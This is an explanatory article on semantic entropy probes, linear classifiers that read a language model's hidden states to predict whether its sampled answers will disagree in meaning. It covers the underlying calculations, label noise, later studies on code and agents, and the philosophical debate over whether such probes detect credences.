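# Hidden-state probes that predict semantic entropy before a language model answers

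## Semantic entropy, hidden states and credence

A semantic entropy probe is a small statistical classifier that reads a large language model's internal state at the end of a question or an answer. It predicts whether the model's answers would mostly agree or scatter if someone asked the question many times. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Semantic Entropy Probes* as a way to detect hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, with little computation. Measuring the scatter directly requires generating five to ten extra answers per question. The probe needs no extra answers, and it works even on the internal state before the model has produced the first word of its answer. It is open to dispute whether the probe detects a state of uncertainty inside the model or only forecasts the model's behavior well.

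### How a language model produces an answer

Language models operate on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, the model estimates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) give the example of asking a model who directed the film *Fight Club*, where the first draw may give "David" and the next "Fincher". Because each token is drawn at random, a second run on the same question can end in a different answer.

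The user controls some of the odds. The model gives each token $k$ a raw score $x_k$, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{x_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature. A value below 1 shifts probability towards tokens that are already likely, and a value above 1 makes the probabilities more even. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) notes that lowering the temperature improves the text but makes it less varied. Two other common settings discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds $p$.

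The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Long answers therefore have tiny probabilities even when each token is likely. For example, an answer of fifty tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a probability of about 0.000014.

### Wording and meaning

That product applies to one exact string, but most users care about what an answer means. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that a model may split its probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" without being uncertain about which city is the capital. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, had earlier described the same effect in multiple-choice tests, where different wordings of one answer compete for a fixed amount of probability. GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability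 than "Canada" when asked for the most populous nation in North America, but it favors "Canada" if the first option is written as "U.S. of A." The rare phrasing lowers the option's probability, and a user can't tell from the probability alone that phrasing is the cause.

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ it equals $-\sum p_k \ln p_k$, in units called nats. It is zero when one outcome has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more outcomes. Kuhn and colleagues give an example in which a model, asked for the capital of France, assigns 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". The entropy over these three strings is 0.94 nats. The first two strings mean the same thing, and adding their probabilities gives a distribution of 0.9 and 0.1, whose entropy is 0.33 nats. This second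 figure is the semantic entropy, which is the entropy of the model's answers after grouping those with the same meaning.

### Calculating semantic entropy

Nobody can list every string a model might produce, so researchers estimate semantic entropy from a sample. They draw $N$ answers (usually ten) to the same question, sort them into semantic clusters (groups of answers that mean the same thing), and compute the entropy from the share of answers in each cluster.

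The sorting relies on entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and two answers go into the same cluster only if each entails the other. Both directions are needed because a precise answer usually entails a vague one, but not the reverse. The test must also include the question, since the word "Paris" asserts nothing on its own. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that other researchers had trained to label pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neither. The clustering program compares each answer in turn with one member of each existing cluster and starts a new cluster if none matches. When the team labelled 300 generations by hand, the entailment test was right in 92.7% of cases on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage.

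The remaining clustering errors can inflate semantic entropy. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe a question about the launch date of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service. Some sampled answers gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998. These answers are compatible, but the clustering separated them, so the question received a high semantic entropy. The measure therefore depends partly on the method used to judge whether answers mean the same thing, and the right method varies with the task. For computer code, *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) replaces entailment with a comparison of what the generated programs do, using symbolic execution, which works out a program's behaviour over whole ranges of inputs.

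Kossen and colleagues use the discrete version of the measure, which ignores token probabilities and only counts answers. If cluster $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $N$ sampled answers, and there are $K$ clusters, then

$$p_k = \frac{n_k}{N}, \qquad H_{SE} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

Their paper gives the divisor of the shares as $K$ instead of $N$. This must be a slip, because dividing by $K$ would generally give shares that don't add up to 1, and Farquhar and colleagues define each share as a proportion of all the sampled answers.

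Suppose a model gives ten answers when asked which city hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics. Seven are St. Louis in various wordings, two are Chicago and one is Paris.

| Meaning | Answers | Share $p_k$ | $-p_k \ln p_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis | 7 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Chicago | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Paris | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

The semantic entropy is 0.80 nats. Ten answers with one meaning would give 0, an even split between two meanings would give 0.69, and ten different meanings would give $\ln 10 = 2.30$, the maximum for ten samples. The formula uses only the sizes of the clusters, so the result would still be 0.80 if seven answers had said Chicago and two St. Louis, and a model that gave the same wrong city ten times would score 0. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They offer semantic entropy as a detector of confabulations, which they define as wrong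 answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next, and they exclude errors that a model repeats consistently.

Models make arbitrary errors often enough for semantic entropy to be useful. In Kuhn and colleagues' TriviaQA experiment, ten sampled answers contained an average of 3.89 distinct meanings when the model got the question wrong and 1.89 when it got it right.

### How firm is the number?

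An estimate such as 0.80 tends to be too low, because a small sample misses rare meanings and the formula assigns them zero probability. For $r$ possible outcomes and $n$ samples, the shortfall is about $(r-1)/2n$ nats, a classical result that *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) restates. With three meanings and ten answers, the shortfall is about 0.1 nats, though this is rough because the approximation assumes a large sample.

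*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compared discrete semantic entropy on five models with a reference estimate from 100 answers that also used the token probabilities. At the usual sample sizes, the discrete estimate was too low on average. The gap was widest on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions that can have up to fifteen reference answers. There the mean squared error of the ten-answer estimate ranged from 1.64 to 2.04, a typical error of about 1.3 to 1.4 nats for an estimate that cannot exceed 2.30. A correction for unseen meanings reduced the mean squared error to between 0.69 and 0.83. No correction can remove the bias completely, because unbiased estimators of discrete entropy do not exist in general, as *SENECA* (2026) notes. Semantic entropy probes are trained on labels of this kind. Kossen and colleagues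 only sort questions into high and low entropy, so the exact value matters less, but a question near the threshold can easily be mislabeled.

Semantic entropy also depends on the sampling temperature. If the three cities are simplified to single tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at temperature 1, the softmax formula gives 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5, with an entropy of 0.35 nats. At temperature 2, the entropy is 1.02 nats. The model is the same in all three cases. A semantic entropy value therefore always describes a model under particular sampling settings, which for Kossen and colleagues were temperature 1, top-p 0.9 and top-k 50.

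### Hidden states, linear probes and AUROC

To get from the question to its first probabilities, the model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for each token, drawing on the tokens around it. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Llama-2-7B, one of the openly available models that Kossen and colleagues studied, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers; the larger Llama-2-70B has 80 layers and hidden states of 8,192 numbers. The model computes the logits for the first token of the answer from the final layer's output at the last token of the input. The hidden states at that last token, which Kossen and colleagues call the token before generation, therefore exist before any part of the answer does.

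A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads some property off a hidden state. It multiplies each number in the vector $h$ by a weight, adds the results and a constant $b$, and squeezes the sum into a probability:

$$P(\text{high semantic entropy}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training fits the weights $w$ to example questions with known labels and leaves the language model unchanged. The probe is deliberately simple, because a large network trained on hidden states might compute the label from other information in the vector, whereas a weighted sum can do little more than read out what the model has already computed.

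Researchers score probes by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen question with high semantic entropy a higher score than a randomly chosen question with low semantic entropy. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 0.8 means the probe orders four pairs out of five correctly, and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe whose probabilities are all far too high can still reach 1.

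The literature also uses AUROC to measure how well semantic entropy separates wrong answers from right ones, which is a different task from predicting semantic entropy itself. Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers with semantic entropy, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without clustering, over 30 combinations of models and question sets. An AUROC of 0.790 for a probe that predicts semantic entropy would measure how well it predicts agreement among answers, all of which could be false.

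### Credence

A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks it is as likely as not to rain tomorrow has a credence of 0.5 that it will. Keeling and Street observe that researchers regularly attribute credences to language models, and that one way they do this is by counting answers. If a model is asked who directed a film and names Fincher in 95 of 100 independent trials, the researchers infer that it has a credence of about 0.95 that Fincher directed it.

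Keeling and Street doubt this step. Output probabilities attach to tokens and credences attach to propositions, so something has to connect the two. Temperature and sampling method also distort the counts. They think sampling at temperature 1 without discarding any tokens avoids the distortion, but the top-p and top-k settings of Kossen and colleagues do not quite meet that condition. Even without the distortion, Keeling and Street find no positive account of why the frequency of an answer should track a credence, if the model has any.

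Semantic clustering brings a model's output probabilities closer to credences, because it assigns them to meanings rather than strings. In the Olympics example, one could read the shares 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 as credences in three propositions about the host city. Semantic entropy compresses these shares into one number, 0.80, which describes the question rather than any particular answer, so it cannot itself be a credence that the host was St. Louis. At most, it could reflect credences that the model has, or amount to a more general state of being unsure. Philosophers dispute what a state must do to count as a credence. Keeling and Street mean a real mental state that helps to explain behaviour, and they judge the evidence for such states in language models inconclusive.

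Kossen and colleagues regard semantic entropy as "an inherent property of the model" that its hidden states should encode, and they read the success of their probes as strong evidence that those states capture the model's uncertainty over meanings. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026), which discusses a similar set-up with web search, more cautiously calls semantic entropy a behavioural measure and the hidden states candidate carriers of uncertainty.

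At the last token of the question about the 1904 Olympics, the model has not yet produced the ten answers needed to calculate semantic entropy. A probe can still estimate from the hidden state whether that entropy, 0.80 in this example, will count as high or low. One possible explanation is that the model is already uncertain about which city is right, and this uncertainty later causes its answers to vary. Another is that the probe has learned which hidden states tend to precede varied answers. In that case, its success would be evidence about the model's future output but would not show whether the model has any confidence in St. Louis.

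## How the probes are built and what they predict before the first token

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained language models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. This work came before semantic entropy probes, and the models made the estimate from the question alone, before answering. To create training labels, the team sampled many answers to each question and checked how many were correct. The estimates were good on familiar kinds of question and partly carried over to new tasks, where they matched the real success rates less closely.

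Kossen and colleagues changed both the target and the method. Their probes predict whether the sampled answers agree with one another, so they can be trained on any large set of questions without an answer key. Unlike Kadavath and colleagues, who trained the language model itself, they left the model unchanged and fitted only a logistic regression to its hidden states.

### Collecting the training data

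For each training question, the model first writes one answer by greedy decoding, always taking the most probable next token. The program saves the hidden states at every layer for two positions: the token before generation and the second-last token, which is the last token of the answer before the end-of-text marker. The model then answers the same question ten more times at temperature 1, and the semantic entropy of those ten answers becomes the training target for the saved hidden states.

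Kossen and colleagues collected 2,000 such pairs for short answers and 1,000 for long ones. The larger set takes 22,000 generations, at eleven answers per question, but these only have to be run once.

The prompts end with the cue "Answer:", so the last token before generation is part of that cue rather than the question. Its hidden state can still carry information about the whole question, because each layer draws on the earlier tokens. This hidden state depends only on the input, so it is identical in the greedy run and all ten sampled runs. If a model names St. Louis in seven runs and another city in three, the difference comes entirely from random sampling. The second-last token is part of the greedy answer, so its hidden state can also reflect what that answer is.

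The questions came from four sets:

- TriviaQA, the trivia questions that Kuhn and colleagues had also used
- BioASQ, the biomedical questions
- SQuAD, questions that people wrote about Wikipedia passages
- NQ Open, questions that people typed into Google

For short answers, the prompt asked the model to reply "as briefly as possible" and showed it five worked examples. The replies averaged about 15 characters, and DeBERTa sorted them by meaning. For long answers, the prompt asked for one complete sentence. These replies averaged about 100 characters, and GPT-3.5 sorted them by meaning. The models ranged from Phi-3 Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, to Llama-3-70B, and their accuracy varied widely. Mistral-7B answered 20.7% of the SQuAD questions correctly, and Llama-3-70B answered 88.5% of the TriviaQA questions correctly.

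### Dividing high entropy from low

Semantic entropy is a number, but this kind of classifier needs two classes. Kossen and colleagues label a question "high" if its entropy exceeds a threshold $\gamma^*$ and "low" otherwise. They choose the threshold that makes the entropies within each class as similar as possible:

$$\gamma^* = \arg\min_{\gamma} \left[ \sum_{j:\,H_j < \gamma} (H_j - \bar{H}_{\text{low}})^2 + \sum_{j:\,H_j \ge \gamma} (H_j - \bar{H}_{\text{high}})^2 \right]$$

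Here $H_j$ is the semantic entropy of question $j$, and $\bar{H}_{\text{low}}$ and $\bar{H}_{\text{high}}$ are the averages within the two classes. Regression trees split data by a similar rule.

Suppose six questions have entropies of 0, 0, 0.3, 0.8, 1.6 and 1.9 nats, and the question about the 1904 Olympics is the one at 0.8. A threshold between 0.8 and 1.6 gives a total squared distance of 0.47, and a threshold between 0.3 and 0.8 gives 0.71. The first total is smaller, so the Olympics question is labeled low. A split at the median would put three questions on each side and label it high. A question's label therefore depends on the other questions in the set as well as on its own ten answers.

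The choice of rule made little difference. On long answers from Llama-2-70B, a split into two equal halves gave slightly lower AUROCs than the rule above. The team also tried graded labels between 0 and 1 but saw no improvement in early runs.

Sorting entropies into two classes still discards information. In the example, entropies of 0 and 0.8 get the same label, so the probe isn't trained to distinguish them. A probe output of 0.9 is a probability that entropy is high, not a direct measure of the entropy in nats. A good AUROC shows that a probe can order questions from opposite sides of the threshold, but not that the entropy itself can be recovered from the hidden state.

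### Fitting the weights

Training looks for the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C \sum_i \ln\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot h_i + b)}\right)$$

where $h_i$ is the hidden state for question $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for high entropy and −1 for low. The sum grows when the probe puts questions on the wrong side, and the first term penalises large weights. The constant $C$ sets the balance between them. Kossen and colleagues kept the default setting of scikit-learn, a widely used software library, which is $C = 1$.

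The penalty matters because the probe has more weights than training examples. A probe on one layer of Llama-2-7B has 4,096 weights and is trained on 2,000 questions. Some weighted sum will therefore separate the two classes perfectly for almost any assignment of labels, even a random one. Since a probe could get a perfect score on the training questions without learning anything useful, it has to be judged on new questions.

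To compare layers, the team fitted a separate probe to each one. For their pooled results, they joined the hidden states of five adjacent layers into one vector, which has 20,480 numbers for Llama-2-7B and 40,960 for the two largest models. They chose the five layers with the highest average AUROC on questions of the same kind as the training questions.

| Model | Answers | Layers in the model | Five layers chosen |
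|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | Short | 32 | 21–25 |
| Mistral-7B | Short | 32 | 28–32 |
| Llama-2-7B | Short | 32 | 28–32 |
| Llama-2-70B | Short | 80 | 76–80 |
| Llama-2-70B | Long | 80 | 74–78 |
| Llama-3-70B | Long | 80 | 76–80 |

### Predictions after and before the answer

For short answers, the AUROC for predicting high entropy at the second-last token generally rises with layer depth, reaching 0.7 to 0.95 depending on the model and question set. If the probe's scores for high-entropy and low-entropy questions followed two bell curves of equal width, a cutoff midway between them would misclassify about 36% of questions at an AUROC of 0.7 and about 12% at 0.95. Some of the highest scores deserve less weight. On BioASQ, the AUROC for Llama-2-7B is very high even in early layers, probably because the set has many yes-no questions.

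Kossen and colleagues describe the AUROCs at the token before generation as consistently good and "slightly below" those at the second-last token. They plot these results by layer but don't give the size of the gap in the text. The model has settled on an answer by the second-last token, so the hidden state there can reflect that answer. If this adds little, most of what a linear probe can use to predict semantic entropy is already present when the model has read the question. An operator could use such a probe to make a model decline a question before it uses any computation to generate an answer.

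The best layers depend somewhat on answer length. For short answers, the AUROC tends to rise towards the final layers. For long answers, it peaks more often in intermediate layers, at both token positions. Kossen and colleagues suggest that the last layers mostly predict the next token. In a short answer, that token is often part of the answer itself, such as the first piece of "Chicago". In a full sentence, the next token may be "The", which has little to do with whether the model will name Chicago or St. Louis.

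The layers the team chose for the pooled results fit this pattern poorly. For long answers, they used layers 74 to 78 of Llama-2-70B and 76 to 80 of Llama-3-70B, each of which has 80 layers. This suggests that the intermediate peaks are shallow or occur only on some question sets. The team's explanation is plausible, but they ran no experiment to test it.

They also compared hidden states with other vectors that the model computes, including the output of each layer's feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The hidden states gave the best predictions in this test, which used Llama-2-7B and TriviaQA.

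### Noise in the labels

A probe's quality is limited by its labels, which are coarse because each is calculated from ten answers. Ten answers can form 42 combinations of cluster sizes, so the semantic entropy can take at most 42 values. The smallest value above 0 is 0.33, which occurs when nine answers fall in one cluster and one falls in another.

Suppose a model gives one meaning with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, so the true semantic entropy is 0.33. The chance that all ten answers have the first meaning is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. The question then scores 0, the same as a question on which the model never varies. About 39% of the time, one answer differs and the score is 0.33. In the remaining 26% of cases, at least two answers differ and the score is almost always 0.50 or more. With a threshold of 0.4, this question belongs in the low class, but it would be placed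 in the high class for about a quarter of sets of ten answers.

Questions with more varied answers have the same problem. If the true shares for the Olympics question are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the ten-answer score varies between sets of answers with a standard deviation of about 0.2 nats. Small samples also tend to give scores that are too low, but this matters less here because the team sets the threshold on the same low scores.

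Random labelling errors pull the measured AUROC towards 0.5. If the two classes are the same size and 10% of the labels in each are wrong at random, a probe that separates the true classes perfectly would score 0.90, and a probe with a true AUROC of 0.90 would score 0.82. The real drop is probably smaller, because most wrong labels fall on questions near the threshold, where a good probe gives middling scores. Even so, the published range of 0.7 to 0.95 may understate how well the probes would predict an entropy measured from hundreds of answers.

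For long answers from Llama-2-70B, Kossen and colleagues removed borderline training questions, those whose entropy lay between the 55th and 80th percentiles. Removing them improved the probes mildly, but they found this unnecessary for Llama-3-70B.

Clustering errors can also raise a probe's AUROC. If the entailment test regularly puts "1 October 1998" and "1998" in separate clusters, questions about dates will tend to get high entropy labels even when the model's answers are consistent. A probe can learn to recognise questions about dates, which raises its AUROC because it predicts these labelling errors.

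### Newer models

The five models that Kossen and colleagues tested date from 2023 and 2024, so they are old by 2026 standards. Stronger models may also produce a different mix of labels. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* uses a model with only 1.5 billion parameters because a stronger one might answer most questions consistently and leave few examples of high entropy.

This would make the labels noisier for anyone who splits the questions at the median. If a model gives ten matching answers to more than half of the questions, the median entropy is 0, and a single answer with a different meaning gives a question the high label. In the example above, where the model gives one meaning 90% of the time, the question would get the high label in 65% of cases.

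*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) uses a median split of this kind and otherwise stays close to the 2024 procedure. It takes ten samples at temperature 1, groups them with DeBERTa and fits a logistic regression to the hidden state at the token before generation. It also rescales each number in the hidden state to the same spread before fitting, because the penalty on large weights would otherwise favour the numbers that vary most. The goal is to let a model decline a question before answering, so the study also trains a second probe to predict whether the answer will be correct.

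A related method uses a hidden state to predict how likely the model is to express a given meaning, in any wording, rather than the entropy over all meanings. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) applies it to speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts text and a larger one checks it. When the researchers projected the hidden states onto a two-dimensional map, states with different probabilities fell into distinct regions. This is suggestive, but such maps can distort distances, so the plot is weaker evidence than a test on new examples.

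### Computer code

*When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* tests the probes on three code-writing models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. Here semantic entropy measures whether the programs a model writes for one problem behave differently when run. The main coding problems come from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises.

The team changed both the task and the probe. The new probe reads the last three layers together and passes them through a small neural network with three hidden layers. This network might compute the label itself, so its success is weaker evidence about the language model than a linear probe's would be. The AUROCs for predicting high entropy are below.

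| Model | Second-last token | Token before generation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 0.88 | 0.62 |

On average, the score before generation is lower, 0.73 against 0.80, which agrees with the 2024 result, but the individual scores vary too much to support a firmer conclusion. For Llama, the prediction before generation is better, and for DeepSeek it is only modestly better than guessing. The test set also seems to have been very small. Every accuracy the paper reports for these probes is a multiple of 0.04, as it would be with 25 test problems. If those problems were divided about evenly between the classes, an AUROC of 0.75 would have a standard error of about 0.10.

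Two inconsistencies in the paper add to the doubt. It places the earlier hidden state before any answer token in one passage and after a single token in another. It also gives the accuracy of the Qwen probe after generation as 0.68 in the table and 0.96 in the text, perhaps because the two figures use different cutoffs, which would not affect the AUROCs.

The team also used the early prediction to choose a decoding method. When the probe predicted low entropy, the model wrote its program by greedy decoding, and when it predicted high entropy, the model switched to a slower method that adapts to uncertainty at each token. On 31 HumanEval problems held out for this test, the Llama model solved one more problem than with greedy decoding alone, the Qwen model one fewer and the DeepSeek model two fewer. On 155 harder problems from BigCodeBench, Llama solved four fewer, Qwen seven fewer and DeepSeek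 one more. These results don't measure the probe alone, because the slower method could have spoiled programs that the probe had flagged correctly.

The probe's score also only weakly predicted whether a program passed its tests, with correlations between −0.20 and −0.48. This is partly expected, since semantic entropy misses errors that a model repeats.

### Agents

An agent is a system in which a language model works through a task in several steps. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* tests the probes on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one source. The model has to write a search query, read the results and then answer. The researchers ran this process 20 times per question, grouped the final answers by meaning and labelled each question as high or low entropy. A model that gives one meaning 90% of the time would appear perfectly consistent in only 12%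 of cases with 20 samples, compared with 35% with ten samples.

The researchers took hidden states from layers 7, 14 and 28 while the model was producing its answer, and fitted logistic regressions and small neural networks to them. For both kinds of probe, the AUROC rose with layer depth. The researchers describe it as strong but give the values only in a plot. The questions' official difficulty ratings explained little of the spread, since easy, medium and hard questions produced similar numbers of distinct answers.

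In this experiment, the model has already written a query and read the results by the time the probe makes its prediction, so the experiment does not test prediction before the first token. Ten answers to a trivia question all start from the same hidden state, but 20 runs of an agent may involve different queries and search results. The probe therefore has to estimate the spread across all the runs from the hidden state of one.

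In *LProp*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested semantic entropy probes on agents that take up to six steps. They used 1,024 test questions in each of three settings: Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, and Qwen3-8B on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning. They trained the probe to predict semantic entropy but scored it on how well it separated wrong final answers from right ones. It reached AUROCs of 0.69, 0.79 and 0.67, compared with 0.75, 0.83 and 0.69 for semantic entropy measured from ten full runs.

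The probe scored within 0.02 to 0.06 of the measure it predicts, without the ten extra runs. Shi and colleagues also averaged the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities over a single run, a simpler method that requires no training. This scored 0.71, 0.80 and 0.66, slightly better than the probe in both HotpotQA settings and slightly worse on StrategyQA.

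## The case that the probes find an internal state of uncertainty

Kossen and colleagues argue for an internal state of uncertainty by comparing semantic entropy with truth. Semantic entropy is a property of the model itself, while the truth of an answer depends on facts outside the model, and truth labels can be wrong. They therefore expected a probe to extract semantic entropy more easily than truth.

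Kossen and colleagues also suggest what the internal state might be. To answer a question about the 1904 Olympics, a model has to retrieve the relevant facts in its earlier layers. If that retrieval fails, the later hidden states may reflect the failure, which would also cause the model's answers to vary in meaning. Such a state could arise on any subject, which would explain why entropy probes detect wrong answers on unfamiliar question sets better than accuracy probes do. An accuracy probe may only learn, for example, that the model is good at geography, which doesn't help on a test without geography questions. Kossen and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation and leave the details to future research.

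*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* extends the idea to a model that searches the web. The model's hidden state may then also reflect how much the search results cover and whether they conflict. That is still uncertainty, but it is a general doubt about the task, so it is less like a credence in one particular answer.

### Is entropy easier to predict than accuracy?

To support their argument, Kossen and colleagues trained some probes to predict high or low semantic entropy and others to predict whether the model's answer was correct, then scored each kind on its own target. The comparison covers short answers from Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-70B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3 Mini. It uses hidden states from the second-last token and test questions that resemble the training questions. AUROC does not depend on how many questions fall in each class, so the team treats it as a measure of how hard a target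 is to predict. They describe the AUROCs for entropy as "significantly higher" than those for correctness, but they show the values only as curves by layer and give no average gap.

One would expect this result whether or not the model has an internal state of uncertainty. The model's weights, the prompt and the sampling settings determine how much its answers vary, while their correctness also depends on facts about the world.

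Suppose a model answers 50 questions consistently and gets 40 right, and answers another 50 inconsistently and gets 15 right. A probe that perfectly separates the two groups has an AUROC of 1 for entropy, but its scores have an AUROC of 0.75 for correctness. This gap doesn't depend on why the answers vary. An accuracy probe could do better only if the hidden state also contained information about which consistent answers are wrong. If the model learned a false claim from its training text, the hidden state may not contain that information.

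A model and its sampling settings determine how long its answers tend to be, just as they determine its semantic entropy, so length is an inherent property in the same sense. Yet a probe that predicted length well would hardly show that the model has an attitude towards length.

The comparison has other weaknesses. For short answers, the correctness labels come from an automatic score of how many words the answer shares with a reference answer, so a right answer in unusual wording can count as wrong. Kossen and colleagues acknowledge that correctness labels can be noisy, but their comparison can't separate the effect of this noise from that of what the hidden state contains. They could also choose the cutoff between high and low entropy, but not the one between right and wrong answers. This probably matters less, because the choice made little difference.

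The gap in predictability is therefore only weak evidence that the probes find an internal state of uncertainty rather than make a good forecast. The suggestion that failed retrieval produces a state of doubt could still be right, but it needs other evidence. The evidence required depends on what a credence is.

### Three accounts of credence

Dispositional accounts define a credence by what someone is inclined to do. Jackson's *The Cognitive Science of Credence* gives the classic version, which uses bets. A person has a credence of 0.7 that St. Louis hosted the 1904 Games if 70 cents is the price at which they would buy or sell a ticket that pays a dollar if it did. In a well-known counterexample that Jackson takes from the philosophers Eriksson and Hájek, a Zen monk is confident that the mountain before him is Everest but has no preferences, and so no inclination to bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia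 of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) lists other relevant dispositions, such as agreeing with a claim, being surprised if it proves false and relying on it when planning.

On this kind of account, a model's internal structure matters only because it produces the behaviour. Naming St. Louis in seven answers out of ten is a relevant disposition but not enough. The model should also give a probability near 70% when asked, and accept or refuse bets accordingly. Goals complicate the test, because two people with the same credence will act differently if they want different things. *Probabilism*, a textbook chapter on rational choice, handles this by first assuming that the agent cares only about money.

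Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran a test of this kind. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, 16 prompts asked for probabilities or decisions about the same yes-or-no question. Some prompts set a probability threshold for acting, some gave the costs of each kind of error, and some offered a bet. The researchers then asked whether a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, read as the model's degree of belief, could account for all 16 responses. For a yes-or-no decision $j$, they assumed

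$$\ln\frac{P(a_j = 1)}{1 - P(a_j = 1)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

where $a_j = 1$ means that the model takes the action, and $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ are constants for that prompt. The formula is deliberately rigid, because a flexible enough one could fit any behaviour with a single number.

Smolin and Wilder estimated a hidden number, $z$, from a model's probability judgments and used it to predict the model's decisions. They also estimated $z$ from the decisions and used it to predict the probability judgments. For highly capable models, the predictions ordered 80% to 95% of response pairs correctly. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the results.

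On a dispositional account, this is good evidence that some models have something like credences. It doesn't show that semantic entropy probes detect them, because Smolin and Wilder inferred $z$ from outputs alone. To test whether they do, a study could check whether a probe's score is highest when $z$ is near 0.5 and falls as $z$ approaches 0 or 1. The study would need recent models, since the ones in the original probe experiments may be too weak to behave so coherently.

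Functional accounts define a mental state by its causes and effects, including its effects on other mental states. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) points out that functionalism can't settle whether an AI system has beliefs until someone specifies the role that beliefs play. That role could be drawn from common-sense statements about belief or from scientific theories of human thought. An AI system may not fit the scientific theories because its internal workings are so different from a human's.

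Credence, in the everyday sense, changes with evidence and guides decisions together with a person's goals. Kossen and colleagues have some evidence that what the probes detect changes with evidence. When they added to the prompt a passage containing the answer, the probe's predictions of high entropy fell. The probes offer no evidence about whether it guides decisions.

On representational accounts, believing a proposition requires an internal representation of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the representation must also play a belief-like role, which means being available for reasoning and planning. A correlation between an internal state and a fact is not enough. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field and, in the northern hemisphere, guide them down to safer water with less oxygen. The philosopher Fred Dretske held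 that the magnets represent the direction of that safer water because that is their function, but he denied that the bacteria have beliefs because they lack a connected set of such systems shaped by learning. A successful probe shows that an internal state correlates with a fact, but not that the state has the function of representing that fact or plays a belief-like role.

The requirements that a representational account places on a credence are less clear. Jackson notes that philosophers have largely not applied representational and functional theories of belief to credence. One option she discusses treats a high credence that St. Louis was the host as an ordinary belief that it probably was. Rowbottom (2021), in *How can representationalism accommodate degrees of belief?*, appeals instead to a person's dispositions to form representations and to take attitudes towards them. This might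 suit a model that has not yet settled on an answer but is disposed to settle on St. Louis in seven runs out of ten. However, the model would have to be disposed to represent St. Louis as the host, and printing the city's name may not amount to that.

The state a probe detects could be a credence even though the probe only divides entropy crudely into high and low. As Jackson points out, many philosophers now accept that credences can be vague and even incoherent.

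### Keeling and Street's argument

Keeling and Street ask what researchers mean when they attribute confidence to language models, whether such confidence exists and whether anyone can measure it. They think most researchers mean the attribution literally. Researchers attribute confidence in claims about the world, so they can't just be using the word as shorthand for token probabilities. Many also want models to report their own confidence honestly, not just to produce useful numbers, and they recognise that a model could give reliable probabilities merely by imitating a person who does.

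Keeling and Street consider an inference to the best explanation as an argument that models have credences, or degrees of confidence. A model can follow text commands through a simulated space and then describe the layout. Credences about the layout might explain this ability, but so might statistical patterns in language. Keeling and Street give more weight to earlier work by other researchers, which showed that probes can tell true statements from false ones better than chance. This result makes it plausible that models have attitudes of some kind towards propositions.

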